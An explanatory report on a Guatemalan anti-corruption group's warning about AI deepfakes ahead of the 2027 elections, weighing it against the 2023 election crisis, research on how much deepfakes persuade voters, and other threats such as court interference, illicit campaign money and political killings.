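# The Acción Ciudadana report on AI deepfakes and Guatemala's 2027 elections

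## The report, its authors and the 2027 elections

In late November 2026 Acción Ciudadana, a Guatemalan anti-corruption organisation, published a report on the risks that artificial intelligence and other digital threats pose to the country's 2027 general elections. Guatemalans will then elect a president, a Congress and every mayor, four years after an election whose result prosecutors spent months trying to undo. According to *Deepfakes y desinformación* (2026), published in the Guatemalan daily Prensa Libre on 27 November, Acción Ciudadana uses the report to warn about the use of AI and to advise citizens on how to identify misleading content, verify it and avoid amplifying it during the campaign.

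The advice is for voters, so its value depends on how much harm AI fakes do in an election and whether an ordinary person with a phone can spot them.

### Deepfakes, cheap fakes and disinformation

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. An example is a voice message, sent to thousands of phones the night before the vote, in which a candidate's cloned voice announces her withdrawal. *Inteligencia artificial e integridad de la información* (2025), a study by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, documents deepfakes and manipulated audio in the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico. It found that degrading content disproportionately hit women and LGBTQIA+ candidates. It also found campaigns using generative AI to persuade as well as to deceive. The presence of AI in a campaign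 is therefore little evidence of deception by itself, since a candidate who openly uses an AI-drawn cartoon of himself fools nobody.

A cheap fake is misleading content made without AI. For example, it takes a minute to post genuine footage of burning ballot boxes from an earlier election with today's date. Software that looks for traces of AI will find none, because the footage is real and only the date in the caption is false.

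Disinformation, the broadest of these terms, is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, whatever tools they use. The Argentine fact-checking organisation Chequeado lists the common types in *Desinformación electoral en Latinoamérica y mejores prácticas para contrarrestarla* (2024), including claims that dead people will vote, invented polls and candidate statements, and false instructions about the documents a voter needs. Fact-checkers updated the list with what they saw in seven countries, including Guatemala, in 2023 and 2024. A rumour about dead voters can spread as a plain text message. Defining disinformation by intent is awkward because a person who forwards the rumour in good faith does the same damage as the person who invented it.

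### Acción Ciudadana

Acción Ciudadana was founded in 1996, the year peace accords ended Guatemala's 36-year civil war. In *Informe de sociedad civil*, his report for the organisation, Spiegeler (2025) writes that its central aim is to make citizens aware of, and committed to, transparency and the fight against corruption. It is the Guatemalan chapter of Transparency International, the global anti-corruption network, which last reaccredited it in December 2025, according to the network's *Guatemala* page. The chapter's advice centre offers free and confidential legal help to people who want to report corruption. Transparency International gives Guatemala 26 points out of 100 on its index of perceived public-sector corruption, where lower scores mean more perceived corruption, and ranks it 142nd of 182 countries.

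International IDEA's *Acción Ciudadana*, a note for the group's thirtieth anniversary, credits the group with building networks of citizen auditors across the country and supporting the law on access to public information. Manfredo Marroquín represents the group in public. The Guatemalan press calls him its president, while International IDEA calls him its executive director.

Foreign donors fund at least part of the work, project by project. Norway's development agency and the Danish foreign ministry financed Spiegeler's report on how Guatemala applies the UN convention against corruption. The government of Luxembourg funds the International IDEA project that included the anniversary event. NED's *Acción Ciudadana (AC)* lists grants in 2016 and 2017 from the National Endowment for Democracy, a US Congress-funded foundation, for work that included monitoring government procurement.

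Acción Ciudadana has worked mainly on public money and election observation, and much less on the forensic study of video and audio. Its warning about AI is therefore credible as the view of people who know Guatemalan campaigns well, but other evidence is needed to judge how good the fakes are and who can detect them.

### The Mirador Electoral

On 26 November 2026, the day before Prensa Libre's article on the report, Acción Ciudadana and three other organisations launched the Mirador Electoral, a citizen coalition that will observe the 2027 elections. The name had been used before, and Prensa Libre's *Mirador Electoral pone en marcha su séptima misión* (2026) counts this as the seventh mission. International IDEA calls the Mirador the first national programme of election observation. In 2023 its observers monitored parts of the campaign and election day, as did several other citizen groups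 named in a statement of solidarity by GNDEM, a global network of election monitors.

eP Investiga's *Lanzan Mirador Electoral con una advertencia sobre violencia política* gives the four members of the present coalition:

- Acción Ciudadana;
- Alas de Mariposa, a women's association;
- the Red Nacional de Comisiones y Colectivos Ciudadanos por la Transparencia y Probidad, a national network of local anti-corruption groups;
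- Copdigua.

According to PBI Guatemala, the country project of Peace Brigades International, the network of local groups dates from 2020 and its members use it to exchange methods for fighting corruption. Unlike an office in the capital, these groups offer an observation mission people who already watch their own town halls.

Marroquín said at the launch that the coalition wants to follow the electoral process from start to finish. He began with the budget of the Tribunal Supremo Electoral (TSE), the court that organises elections. The court has about two billion quetzales (some 260 million US dollars) for this election, a sum he called "stratospheric". The observers want to see how the court spends it. They will also compare the accounts that parties file with what the parties actually spend, and try to find out who pays to promote candidates on social networks. Prensa Libre also lists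 possible interference by the courts, and The Rio Times' *Guatemala Vote Watchdogs Launch New Mission* (2026) describes the mission as a watch on campaign money, online lies and court fights.

At the event, Marroquín also raised the risk of political killings, which he wants the TSE and the security forces to plan for in advance, and of manipulation with AI, for which he pointed to Brazil. In eP Investiga's account, he did not rank these dangers. The report on deepfakes therefore covers one of many dangers that its own publisher helped to list. Its timing is probably due in part to the launch, since a group about to monitor AI in the campaign has good reason to explain why. That does not make the warning wrong, but it is a reason to check it against evidence from people who are not launching a mission.

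### What Guatemalans elect, and when

Voters will elect a president and vice-president on a joint ticket, the 160 members of Congress, the mayors and councils of 340 municipalities, and Guatemala's 20 deputies in the Central American Parliament. The constitution forbids a president to serve twice, so the incumbent, Bernardo Arévalo, cannot stand. The constitution and the electoral law also set fairly narrow windows for the election timetable.

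| Stage | Rule | In 2023 | In 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to elections | Second or third week of January | 20 January | January |
| Campaign | From 90 days before the vote until 36 hours before it | 27 March to 23 June | Opens in March |
| First round | A Sunday in June | 25 June | 6, 13, 20 or 27 June |
| Presidential runoff, if no candidate wins more than half the valid votes | A Sunday 45 to 60 days later | 20 August | Between 25 July and 22 August |
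| New president takes office | 14 January of the following year | Just after midnight on 15 January 2024, following delays in Congress | 14 January 2028 |

Parties register their candidates between the call for elections and the opening of the campaign, and seeking votes before the campaign opens is an offence called *campaña anticipada*. When Acción Ciudadana published its report, the official campaign was still about four months away and no candidates had been registered, but Marroquín was already describing how politicians promote themselves on social networks.

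Three institutions can decide how the process ends. The TSE calls the election, registers parties and candidates, enforces the campaign rules, runs the vote and declares the results. Revolorio's *TSE fortalece acciones contra la desinformación electoral*, on the court's website, describes the TSE as the highest electoral authority, subordinate to no other organ of the state. The TSE is also the first to rule on electoral disputes, including complaints about the vote it runs.

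In practice, the Constitutional Court ranks above the Supreme Electoral Tribunal. Anyone who believes that an authority has violated a constitutional right can request an *amparo*, a form of court protection, so disputes over candidacies or results can reach the Constitutional Court. The prosecutor's office, the Ministerio Público, investigates electoral crimes. It can ask judges for search warrants and arrests, and ask for officials to lose their immunity. In 2023 the attorney general's staff used most of these powers against the election itself.

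### The 2023 election and the attempt to overturn it

European Union observers followed both rounds of that election, on 25 June and 20 August, and their *Informe final* (Misión de observación electoral de la Unión Europea, 2023) covers May to early September. Before the first round, the electoral authorities and the courts removed several presidential candidates, including Carlos Pineda, who had been leading in the polls. Sandra Torres, a former first lady, came first with about 16 per cent of all ballots cast. Arévalo, a sociologist and member of Congress, unexpectedly reached the runoff with about 12 per cent. His party, Movimiento Semilla, was small and had campaigned against corruption. There were more spoiled ballots than votes for either Torres or Arévalo.

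Losing parties alleged fraud within days. At their request, the Constitutional Court stopped the TSE from making the results official and ordered a review of the tally sheets, the signed forms on which volunteers at each polling table record their count. The review left Torres and Arévalo in the runoff. MOE-Gt, a citizen observer mission, had also carried out a parallel vote tabulation, in which observers collect the counts from a sample of polling tables and project the national result without using the official system. GNDEM reported that this independent projection confirmed the TSE's published figures.

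The TSE certified the first round on 12 July. The same day, the prosecutor Rafael Curruchiche announced that a criminal judge had suspended Semilla's legal status over allegations that the party had used forged signatures to register years earlier. The Constitutional Court blocked the suspension a day later, and Arévalo stayed on the ballot. He won the runoff with about 61 per cent of the valid votes.

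The prosecutor's office, under Attorney General Consuelo Porras, carried on regardless. Its agents raided TSE premises, opened boxes of ballots in September and took original tally sheets. In October Indigenous authorities led road blockades across the country to demand that Porras resign. At the end of November Congress stripped four TSE magistrates of their immunity in a case about the purchase of vote-reporting software, and on 8 December prosecutors said they considered the election void. The Organization of American States called this an attempted coup. The TSE replied that the results were final, and the following week the Constitutional Court ordered Congress to let the winners take office. Arévalo took the oath just after midnight on 15 January 2024, after hours of delay in Congress.

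The allegations concerned tally sheets, software and party signatures. None of the decisive steps required a fabricated video. They depended on a claim of fraud that enough people might believe and on officials willing to act on it. The Constitutional Court halted the certification of the first round, but then kept Arévalo in the race and finally protected the transfer of power. A different majority on the court could have led to a different president.

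International IDEA (2026) says the system has survived such tension partly because citizens help run the vote through local electoral boards. It also argues that electoral integrity in Guatemala no longer depends only on counting votes correctly, and lists disinformation among the current risks, along with excessive use of the courts and opaque political finance.

### The appointments of 2026

The leadership of all three institutions has changed since then. In the first half of 2026 Guatemala renewed the TSE and the Constitutional Court and got a new attorney general. Guatemalans call these processes "second-degree elections" because Congress, the president, the courts, the universities and the bar association choose the officials instead of the voters. At the government's request, the European Union sent a mission of four experts to follow the processes from November 2025 to May 2026. The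 Misión de Acompañamiento de la Unión Europea's *Informe final* (2026) concludes that they brought in some people whom the public sees as more independent but failed to restore trust in the institutions.

The experts criticized the selection of the TSE most strongly. A nominating commission draws up the shortlist, and by law the rector of the public university, San Carlos, chairs it. Many Guatemalans dispute that rector's legitimacy because the 2022 vote that gave him the post excluded many electors. The commission broadcast its sessions live but switched off the microphones while its members scored the candidates. They went through 178 files, some very long, in one day and interviewed no one. They then approved the shortlist without any real debate on the formal objections to several names, and left out people with long electoral experience.

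Congress held public interviews, and deputies asked the candidates where they stood on the disputes of 2023. The magistrates it elected have little direct experience of running elections, and several analysts told the mission they saw the outcome as a bargain between parliamentary groups. EU SEE's *Panorama del Ambiente Habilitante* (2026), a report on conditions for civil society, also notes complaints of opacity and alleged political interference across the whole round of appointments.

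Five bodies each name one magistrate and one substitute to the Constitutional Court, and no common rules bind them. Arévalo invited applications, although the law did not require it, and received 76. His appointee presides over the court for its first year under a rotation by age. The new term began in the spring of 2026, so another magistrate should preside by June 2027 and during the runoff, unless the court is slow to rotate. The Supreme Court chose behind closed doors and reappointed two magistrates from the outgoing bench, one of them a substitute whom the United States had placed on a sanctions list over alleged corruption. At the University of San Carlos, council members whose terms had expired took part in the choice despite court rulings ordering their replacement.

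The president names the attorney general from a commission's shortlist. The mission found this process more public than the others, but criticised the commission for giving more weight to formal credentials and years of practice than to independence and integrity. Even with a new attorney general, the experts still list cases against Indigenous leaders over the peaceful protests of 2023 and proceedings against TSE magistrates among the prosecutions that worried them.

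The TSE's weak standing makes deepfakes harder to counter. When a fake recording of a candidate or a forged announcement about polling places circulates, somebody has to deny it, and the denial helps only with people who trust its source. Still, some of the people the EU experts consulted see the new TSE as a chance to return to institutional normality. It has until June to win back credibility, show that it can resist political pressure and improve its procedures.

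## The case that deepfakes threaten the vote

According to Prensa Libre, Acción Ciudadana counts deepfakes and disinformation among the AI risks and digital threats that will test the 2027 elections. Its advice against amplifying disinformation suggests that it sees voters as people who may spread fakes as well as be deceived by them.

At the launch of the Mirador Electoral, Manfredo Marroquín said technology is an increasingly dominant subject in elections. He said the coalition will watch how campaigns use it because false news may spread and because AI lends itself to many kinds of manipulation, which makes it a threat to the electoral process. In Brazil, he said, people had "misused" AI to distort and deceive voters. eP Investiga does not quote him giving a Guatemalan example.

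Other people who know Guatemalan elections share the worry. In *Guatemala: fragilidad institucional y violencia política*, a study for International IDEA, Erazo and Texaj (2026) write that AI exposes political systems to highly realistic content that can shape how citizens think and attack the rules of democracy. They interviewed Marielos Fuentes, who directs the civic group Guatemala Visible and belongs to the observer mission MOE-Gt. She thinks society can fight the effects of disinformation but cannot stop the techniques from advancing, so people have to learn to detect the campaigns. Acción Ciudadana bases its advice to voters on much the same idea.

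The best argument for the warning is that AI can now cheaply produce material that looks and sounds like evidence of fraud. The people who claimed fraud in 2023 had plenty of accounts to spread the claim and prosecutors willing to act on it, but they had no convincing evidence.

### From a candidate's voice to a family chat

The path that worries those who give the warning has five steps.

1. Someone gathers recordings of the target. Politicians publish these themselves. In 2023 candidates at every level campaigned extensively online, according to the European Union's observers, and one livestreamed rally contains more speech than voice-cloning software needs.
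2. Software turns the recordings into a new voice message or video. A voice message is the easier of the two, since there is no face to get wrong and listeners expect poor sound.
3. A netcenter, as Guatemalans call an organised group of fake or paid accounts that promotes or attacks people online, posts the result from many accounts at once. It then seems to come from several places, some of which look like news outlets.
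4. Ordinary people forward it to private WhatsApp groups. By now it comes from a cousin or a neighbour, and nobody in the group can see who posted it first.
5. The candidate or a fact-checker finds out, establishes what is false and publishes a correction. This may take a day. The correction appears on a public page, and nothing carries it back to the groups that received the fake.

Only the second step is new. Netcenters, private groups and slow corrections all existed in 2023, and a false text message could spread the same way. AI can cheaply produce what seems to be first-hand proof, in the target's own voice. How much of the warning is specific to AI depends on how much more a fake voice persuades people than a false caption does.

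The last two steps are the best documented in Guatemala. Four Guatemalan news organisations (Ojoconmipisto, Agencia Ocote, El Intercambio and Plaza Pública) worked together in 2023 as the alliance Guatemala Leaks to find and refute false stories and spread the true version on social networks. But Erazo and Texaj report that many false stories circulated in private chats and groups of people who trust one another. Fact-checkers cannot see into those groups, and the two researchers think this makes corrections less effective and the audience easier to manipulate.

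Poor internet access may make the threat worse. In the 2018 census, 71 per cent of people in towns and 51 per cent in the countryside had a mobile phone, but less than 30 per cent of the population had access to the internet, a computer or broadband. Those figures have probably risen since, but a person with a little mobile data can play a forwarded voice message and may not have enough left to check it. Language is another obstacle, because a denial that the electoral court issues only in Spanish would not reach some of the people who heard the fake. In 2023 the EU observers found very little official voter education in Indigenous languages, and what there was came very late.

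Sources disagree about how much voters rely on social networks for news. Gustavo Berganza, who directs the research association DOSES and belongs to MOE-Gt, told Erazo and Texaj that social networks are citizens' main source of information. The EU observers said the main source was radio and television. If the observers are right, a fake shared on WhatsApp would miss much of the electorate unless a broadcaster repeated it.

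### Netcenters and disinformation in the 2023 campaign

During the 2023 campaign, EU observers found that fake and anonymous accounts were widely used on Facebook, X and TikTok for smear campaigns and attacks on selected people. In the first round, the targets were mainly Edmund Mulet, the Cabal party's presidential candidate, and the TSE. In the second round, the accounts attacked Arévalo and Semilla and continued to attack the TSE. Many of these attacks ran as paid advertisements on Facebook and other Meta platforms, bought by third parties rather than by candidates' campaigns.

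Some netcenters posed as news media and published the same false story on several platforms at the same time. Others circulated false items that imitated CNN or the Guatemalan news site Soy502. Erazo and Texaj, who draw here on the EU mission's findings, also mention misleading opinion polls that reached voters through paid advertising. Netcenters harassed people with no link to any party because they held leadership positions.

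Much of the content had little to do with what the candidates proposed. It accused Semilla of secretly planning to expropriate land, raise taxes, legalise abortion and same-sex marriage, restrict religious freedom and introduce communism. Some posts presented the United Nations' 2030 development goals as a "globalist agenda" and tied Semilla to it. Francisco Rodríguez, the director of Plaza Pública, told Erazo and Texaj that the messages appealed to fear and raised topics nobody was debating, such as reproductive rights.

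The story of a stolen election changed as the year went on. MOE-Gt distinguished three moments:

- Before the first round, the claim fed on the authorities' refusal or cancellation of several presidential candidacies.
- After the first round, it grew alongside the prosecutors' actions against the TSE, its citizens' registry and Semilla.
- After the runoff, it shifted to the system for transmitting preliminary results, the TREP, and alleged a conspiracy between the TSE and Semilla.

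MOE-Gt found that people systematically produced and spread false or slanted accusations, at regular intervals and on a scale unprecedented in the country's elections. The EU observers saw coordinated accusations of fraud from the day after the first round and attributed them to actors linked to far-right groups and the military hierarchy. The observers' monitoring found no basis for Sandra Torres's claim that Arévalo was behind an online smear campaign against her.

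Fake accounts, imitation news items, bogus polls and paid advertisements need no AI, so the 2023 campaign supports the part of the argument about distribution but doesn't show what deepfakes would add. It is also poor evidence that disinformation wins votes, because Arévalo, the main target in the second round, won easily. Rodríguez thinks the messages did have an effect, but added that people went out to vote anyway. Although the campaign failed to defeat Arévalo, it remained useful as preparation for the claim that he had stolen the election. Berganza described accounts that cheered on the prosecutors' intervention and amplified candidates who alleged fraud after the runoff.

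The people who ran these operations may still be active. In *Guía de comunicación política*, a communications manual for civil society groups that Oxfam published in Guatemala, Amparo Marroquín and José Luis Sanz (2025) describe anti-democratic forces with ample money, a strong presence inside the state and sophisticated structures for propaganda and disinformation. Marroquín and Sanz are committed opponents of these forces and do not measure the structures, but their description fits what both observer missions saw two years earlier.

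### The hours around the vote

A fake that appears two months before an election gives its target time to reply and journalists time to trace its source. In the last two days there is hardly time for either. Legal campaigning also ends during those two days, so a candidate may have to answer a fake without campaigning. Some voters will hear the fake on their way to the polling station and the denial only after they have voted.

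How much damage a deepfake does depends on the race. In June 2023 there were 22 presidential candidates, and Arévalo reached the runoff with about 12 per cent of the ballots. When the vote is split among so many candidates, the gap between second and third place can be small, and a fake that takes two or three points from one of them might decide who reaches the runoff. A shift that size would have made no difference in the August runoff, when Arévalo led Torres by more than 20 points. Mayoral races in small towns are probably more exposed than either presidential round, since a few hundred votes can settle them and national fact-checkers are unlikely to be watching.

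The vote count is the other dangerous period. Carlos Luna Villacorta, a former Constitutional Court magistrate with election experience, told the radio station Emisoras Unidas in October 2026 that attempts to destabilise the process with false news would come as the polls close and officials count the votes. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Inteligencia artificial y democracia* that Luna Villacorta urged greater efforts to protect the election, especially as AI-manipulated audio and video become more common. He also asked Guatemalans to trust the citizen-run electoral boards.

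The count is a good moment for a forgery because many people misunderstand the TREP, which publishes preliminary results on election night for information only. In 2023 many took those results as final and official, and anyone who believes that could mistake an ordinary correction for theft. It did not help that, after two failed tenders, the TSE contracted an outside company directly to provide the system, for the first time in the country's democratic history, and published neither the tender documents nor the criteria for its choice. Observers from the Organization of American States nevertheless found that the system worked steadily in both rounds. Most parties had publicly expressed confidence in it before the election, but some of them attacked it after they lost. Torres's party, the UNE, was among those that cast doubt on it, and the EU observers noted that the party offered no solid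 proof.

Suppose on election night in 2027 a recording appears in which a TSE magistrate seems to tell a technician to hold back the results from one department. The TSE denies it within the hour. According to Latinobarómetro, a regional opinion survey that Erazo and Texaj cite, the share of Guatemalans with little or no confidence in the TSE rose from 51.5 per cent in 2006 to 74.7 per cent in 2024. Roughly three in four people would therefore hear the denial from an institution they distrust. Fuentes says 2023 also left the public with a deep distrust of election computers and how they work, so the recording would match what many people already suspect.

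A losing party could then attach the recording to a criminal complaint. Prosecutors acted against the TSE in 2023 without anything so vivid. The forgery would only have to go undetected until a judge signed an order, and by the time experts exposed it, the ballot boxes might be open and the certification on hold. This seems to be the most serious scenario because very few people would have to believe the recording, and some of those who acted on it might know it was false but find it useful.

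Guatemala has defences against this threat, chiefly the signed tally sheets, whose figures no recording can change, and the observers' parallel count. Erazo and Texaj cite the Electoral Integrity Project, an academic index, which gives Guatemala 80 points out of 100 for the count and 47 for its elections overall. Alvarez reports that in the radio discussion with Luna Villacorta, the new attorney general, Gabriel García Luna, said that people can use AI for good or ill and that his office concentrates on possible crimes such as the manipulation of information. One interview is limited evidence, but an attorney general who treats forged recordings as crimes is a better safeguard than one who opens investigations based on them.

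### Attacks on women candidates

Deepfakes can also harm women in politics in a way that hardly depends on anyone believing them. A fabricated sexual image of a candidate humiliates her even when every viewer knows that software made it, and a correction does not undo the humiliation. The attack does not have to come near election day, since it works best before a woman has decided to stand.

After Guatemala's 2023 election, women held 32 of the 160 seats in Congress and 12 of the 340 mayors' offices. Asociación Civil Diálogos, a Guatemalan research group, sorted violent comments on X during that campaign into insults, threats and harassment, much of it sexist. UN Women found that candidates were often exposed to degrading and defamatory content on social networks. In a focus group that Erazo and Texaj held with six women in politics and public institutions, participants described insults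 about women's looks, age and ethnic origin.

Nobody knows how common such attacks are. Karla López, a researcher at Diálogos, said a national network of observers recorded too few cases of violence against women during the campaign. The numbers changed drastically when researchers searched online platforms with software, including AI. Many victims also keep quiet. Gloria Salvador, who ran for mayor of San Pedro Sacatepéquez, said women put up with the abuse for the sake of their party and do not report it because the law does not define it as an offence.

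For a regional study published in 2022, UN Women and an alliance of free-expression groups interviewed women in 15 countries, including Guatemala, about the effects of online violence. Eighty per cent had cut back their activity on social networks, 40 per cent avoided writing or speaking about subjects in their own field, and a third had changed jobs. Every woman in the study reported some effect from online violence, so the percentages describe women it had already hurt rather than women in public life generally.

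The Guatemalan evidence concerns insults and threats that people typed. The AI-made attacks that International IDEA documented in Brazil and Mexico go further, and there is no technical reason they couldn't happen in Guatemala. This harm requires less of a forger than any other in the warning. A local rival with a phone could do it without a netcenter, perfect timing or a gullible audience.

### AI fakes already found in Guatemala

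Criminals in Guatemala already use deepfake tools. In December 2026 police investigators said that suspects were using AI to pose as police officers in video calls to extort and defraud people. According to Prensa Libre's *PNC investiga a falsos policías que usan IA para extorsionar y estafar* (2026), the gangs also reach victims by phone, WhatsApp, text message and email. If a gang can convincingly impersonate an officer in a live call, a political campaign can certainly produce a fake recorded message.

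Two months earlier Irtra, which runs recreation parks for private-sector workers, disowned a fake that used businessman Ricardo Castillo Sinibaldi's image and voice to promote a supposed investment platform. Irtra said the material appeared to be AI-generated, according to Canal Antigua's *Irtra rechaza uso de imagen y voz de Ricardo Castillo Sinibaldi* (2026). This kind of fraud and a political smear share the first two steps of the path, public recordings and a generated likeness.

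The closest example to a political case is from September 2026, when the television channel Canal Antigua reported a government alert about fake AI videos that impersonated officials. On the same day, the channel covered a US embassy warning about people who spread false news on social networks and claim to have "inside information" on the US government. Díaz (2026), in *Embajada de EE. UU. advierte sobre información falsa difundida en redes*, reports that the embassy accused them of pushing their own agendas and asked the public to check its official accounts. The embassy did not mention AI.

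Chequeado writes that fact-checkers in many of the seven countries it covered had begun to see some of the effects that generative AI could have on the credibility of elections.

These cases show that people in Guatemala can make deepfakes and use them to make money. None involves a candidate's voice or face cloned to influence voters, and the official campaign has not begun.

### The claim of 4,000 per cent growth

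On 10 July 2026, Prensa Libre's *Expertos advierten alcances de la Inteligencia Artificial en la campaña política* (2026) reported a claim by experts that smear campaigns made with AI tools had grown by 4,000 per cent since 2022. The summary at the head of the article does not identify the experts, give any counts or specify a country. The measurement behind the figure has not been traced, and it is unclear whether it covers Guatemala, Latin America or the whole world.

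Growth of 4,000 per cent means 41 times as many. That could be a rise from one campaign to 41, or from 1,000 to 41,000, which would call for very different responses. The starting year also matters, because few people had access to convincing voice or video generators before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Almost anything made with AI has multiplied since, including harmless videos. Guatemala also had no general election in 2022, so a local count would compare a quiet year with the approach to a campaign.

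Even an accurate figure for AI smear campaigns might mislead. If a netcenter switches from writing its smears by hand to writing them with a chatbot, the figure rises even though the number of smears stays the same. The figure would also count a crude cartoon the same as a cloned voice that fools thousands.

Until someone produces the count, the claim should not affect how we judge the danger to the 2027 vote. The Mirador Electoral could provide better evidence, since AI use is among the things it will monitor, according to Prensa Libre. A list of the fakes its observers find, with each one's date, target and platform, would be more useful than any percentage.

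## The case that other dangers are larger

Skeptics of the warning accept that someone could fake a candidate's voice in 2027. But they argue that voters already fall for cruder tricks, that judges, hidden money and gunmen can do more damage to a Guatemalan election, and that alarm about deepfakes gives dishonest politicians an excuse.

### Whether AI adds much

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that AI adds little, partly because people who want false stories can already find as many as they like for free. Most internet users see very little misinformation. A small and very active group consumes most of it, typically strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, and new fakes would compete for that group's limited attention. Better fakes would not change much either, since Photoshop has long made false images look real and most people get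 their news from a few mainstream outlets. The paper cites an estimate that misleading content is so rare compared with reliable news that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. They estimated that the content in each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using a video editor or a voice actor.

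Cheap fakes also far outnumbered deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan cite counts showing they were seven times as common in the United States and more than 20 times as common in Bangladesh. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi saying that his opponent would not win. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the security expert Bruce Schneier said AI did not drive two of the biggest falsehoods of the last weeks of the US campaign, about migrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) found in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* that deceptive items are only a fraction of the political deepfakes online, even during elections.

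People who share Acción Ciudadana's concern can reply that this evidence comes mostly from other kinds of countries. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that they rely on data from wealthy democracies with competitive media and cannot rule out a larger harm elsewhere. They also cite research that conspiracy theories are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests high demand for false stories in Guatemala. Kapoor and Narayanan think their argument applies best to close, polarised races between parties that reach voters equally well, where people already get all the misinformation they want. Guatemala's 2023 presidential race was far more crowded, and Erazo and Texaj report that only 14 per cent of the population had much or some confidence in political parties in 2024. Voters with no party to defend have less reason to reject a recording that damages a candidate.

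Cost also matters more in a small race. In January 2024, a robocall with a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an impersonator could have recorded it about as easily. But the man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost one dollar, according to PolitiFact. A presidential campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars for an impersonator, but that price might deter someone who wants to smear a rival for mayor in a small Guatemalan town. A good impersonator of that rival may also be impossible to find.

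### Deepfakes against other fakes in experiments

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested whether a deepfake fools more people than the same lie in another form. They ran two survey experiments in autumn 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. In the first, participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real news about the Democratic presidential primary. Some participants' feeds also included an invented scandal about the candidate Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a skit by an impersonator. Others saw a campaign attack advertisement or nothing false.

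The video deceived 42 per cent of those who saw it, the audio 44 per cent and the text 42 per cent, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The differences were not statistically significant. The video made people feel worse about Warren, but not significantly more than the fake audio, the fake text or the ordinary attack advertisement did.

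In the second experiment, the same people tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. They were less likely to believe the more scandalous fakes. They did best with one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation, which 89 per cent identified. Only 21 per cent spotted a fake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan.

These results are good evidence that video has no special power, but deepfakes can still do harm, since 42 per cent is a lot of people. Dull fakes may also be more dangerous, because a calm announcement that a polling station has moved would not seem scandalous.

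Newer studies have more mixed results. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested how 2,085 people responded to fakes that accused an innocent politician of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The fake videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation and people's intention to vote for him or her, while text alone did not. It made no difference whether the video was made with AI or conventional editing. A journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases removed it.

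In Ireland, Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could, then tested them on 443 people. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6 per cent of participants falsely remembered the invented event after reading about it, compared with 14 per cent after an audio or video deepfake and 25 per cent after one made with a paid service. The audio deepfake of Simon Harris, a government politician, cut people's desire to vote for him by 31 per cent, and the paid-service video cut it by 23 per cent. The deepfakes of Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader, had no effect on voting intentions, so deepfakes did not consistently influence people more than text did.

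A deepfake can damage a politician's reputation even when viewers don't believe it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants found the fake videos much less believable than real ones but still thought worse of the politicians, especially those they had previously supported. Fact-checks reduced belief in the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations, which conflicts with Dan's result. Most of the damage faded within a week, so the effects of a fake released in April 2027 would have time to fade before the vote, unlike those of a fake released two days before it.

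The claim that AI video is no worse than conventionally edited video has held up fairly well. The claim that text works just as well now looks doubtful, which matters because an editor needs suitable footage. The edited Gandhi video depended on him having said a sentence with "not" in it, but a voice clone can be made to say anything. The Warren experiment dates from 2020 and the Hameleers study from 2021, when actors still supplied the voices and viewers could notice visual glitches. If a paid service could raise the rate of false memories from 14 to 25 per cent in the Irish study, better tools will probably raise it further.

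All these experiments measure a fake's effect on an average viewer. *Beyond the deepfake hype*, an article on a suspected deepfake in Slovakia's 2023 election, repeats the criticism that people who think misinformation has limited effects define effects so narrowly that they look marginal. Surveys would not detect the effect of a forged recording that persuades one judge to halt the certification of results.

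### Courts, money and killings

The second objection to the warning is specific to Guatemala. A deepfake might take a few points from a candidate, but a court can remove the candidate from the ballot. Pineda and others were removed in 2023 without the use of AI. Erazo and Texaj describe officials who apply the law at their own discretion to keep inconvenient politicians out of elections. This undermines the TSE's authority and leaves parties unsure of the rules they are competing under.

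Erazo and Texaj also consider the rules and audits of campaign money too weak, particularly against illegal funds and the growing influence of organised crime. Secret funding hides what a winning candidate owes to donors. Prensa Libre's *Elecciones 2027* (2026) reports that the business federation Cacif also warned in August that organised crime could influence the political realignment before the vote.

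Another danger is the killing of politicians. Prensa Libre's *Nueve políticos vinculados con Vamos figuran entre las víctimas de 18 ataques* (2026) counted 18 armed attacks on mayors, councillors and former candidates between 2024 and September 2026 that killed twelve people and wounded three. Nine of the victims had links to Vamos, the party of former president Alejandro Giammattei. Sanchez's *Violencia y política* (2026) counted nine victims among officials and possible candidates from 2025 to June 2026, and found that mayors and council members suffered most.

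In the autumn the violence reached national figures. On 17 October gunmen killed Juan Francisco Solórzano Foppa, a former prosecutor, at the Campo de Marte, a park in Guatemala City, according to Prensa Libre's *Asesinato de Juan Francisco Solórzano Foppa provoca condenas internacionales* (2026). Solórzano Foppa had repeatedly said that organised crime was entering the political parties. Americas Quarterly's *A Killing in Guatemala Reopens Security Concerns and Old Wounds* (2026) predicts that his death will set the tone for the election. The deputy Julio Portillo was killed soon afterwards. Both men had state protection, and the police had not found the gunmen by early November, according to Prensa Libre's *Ataques contra Solórzano Foppa y Portillo exponen debilidades en seguridad* (2026).

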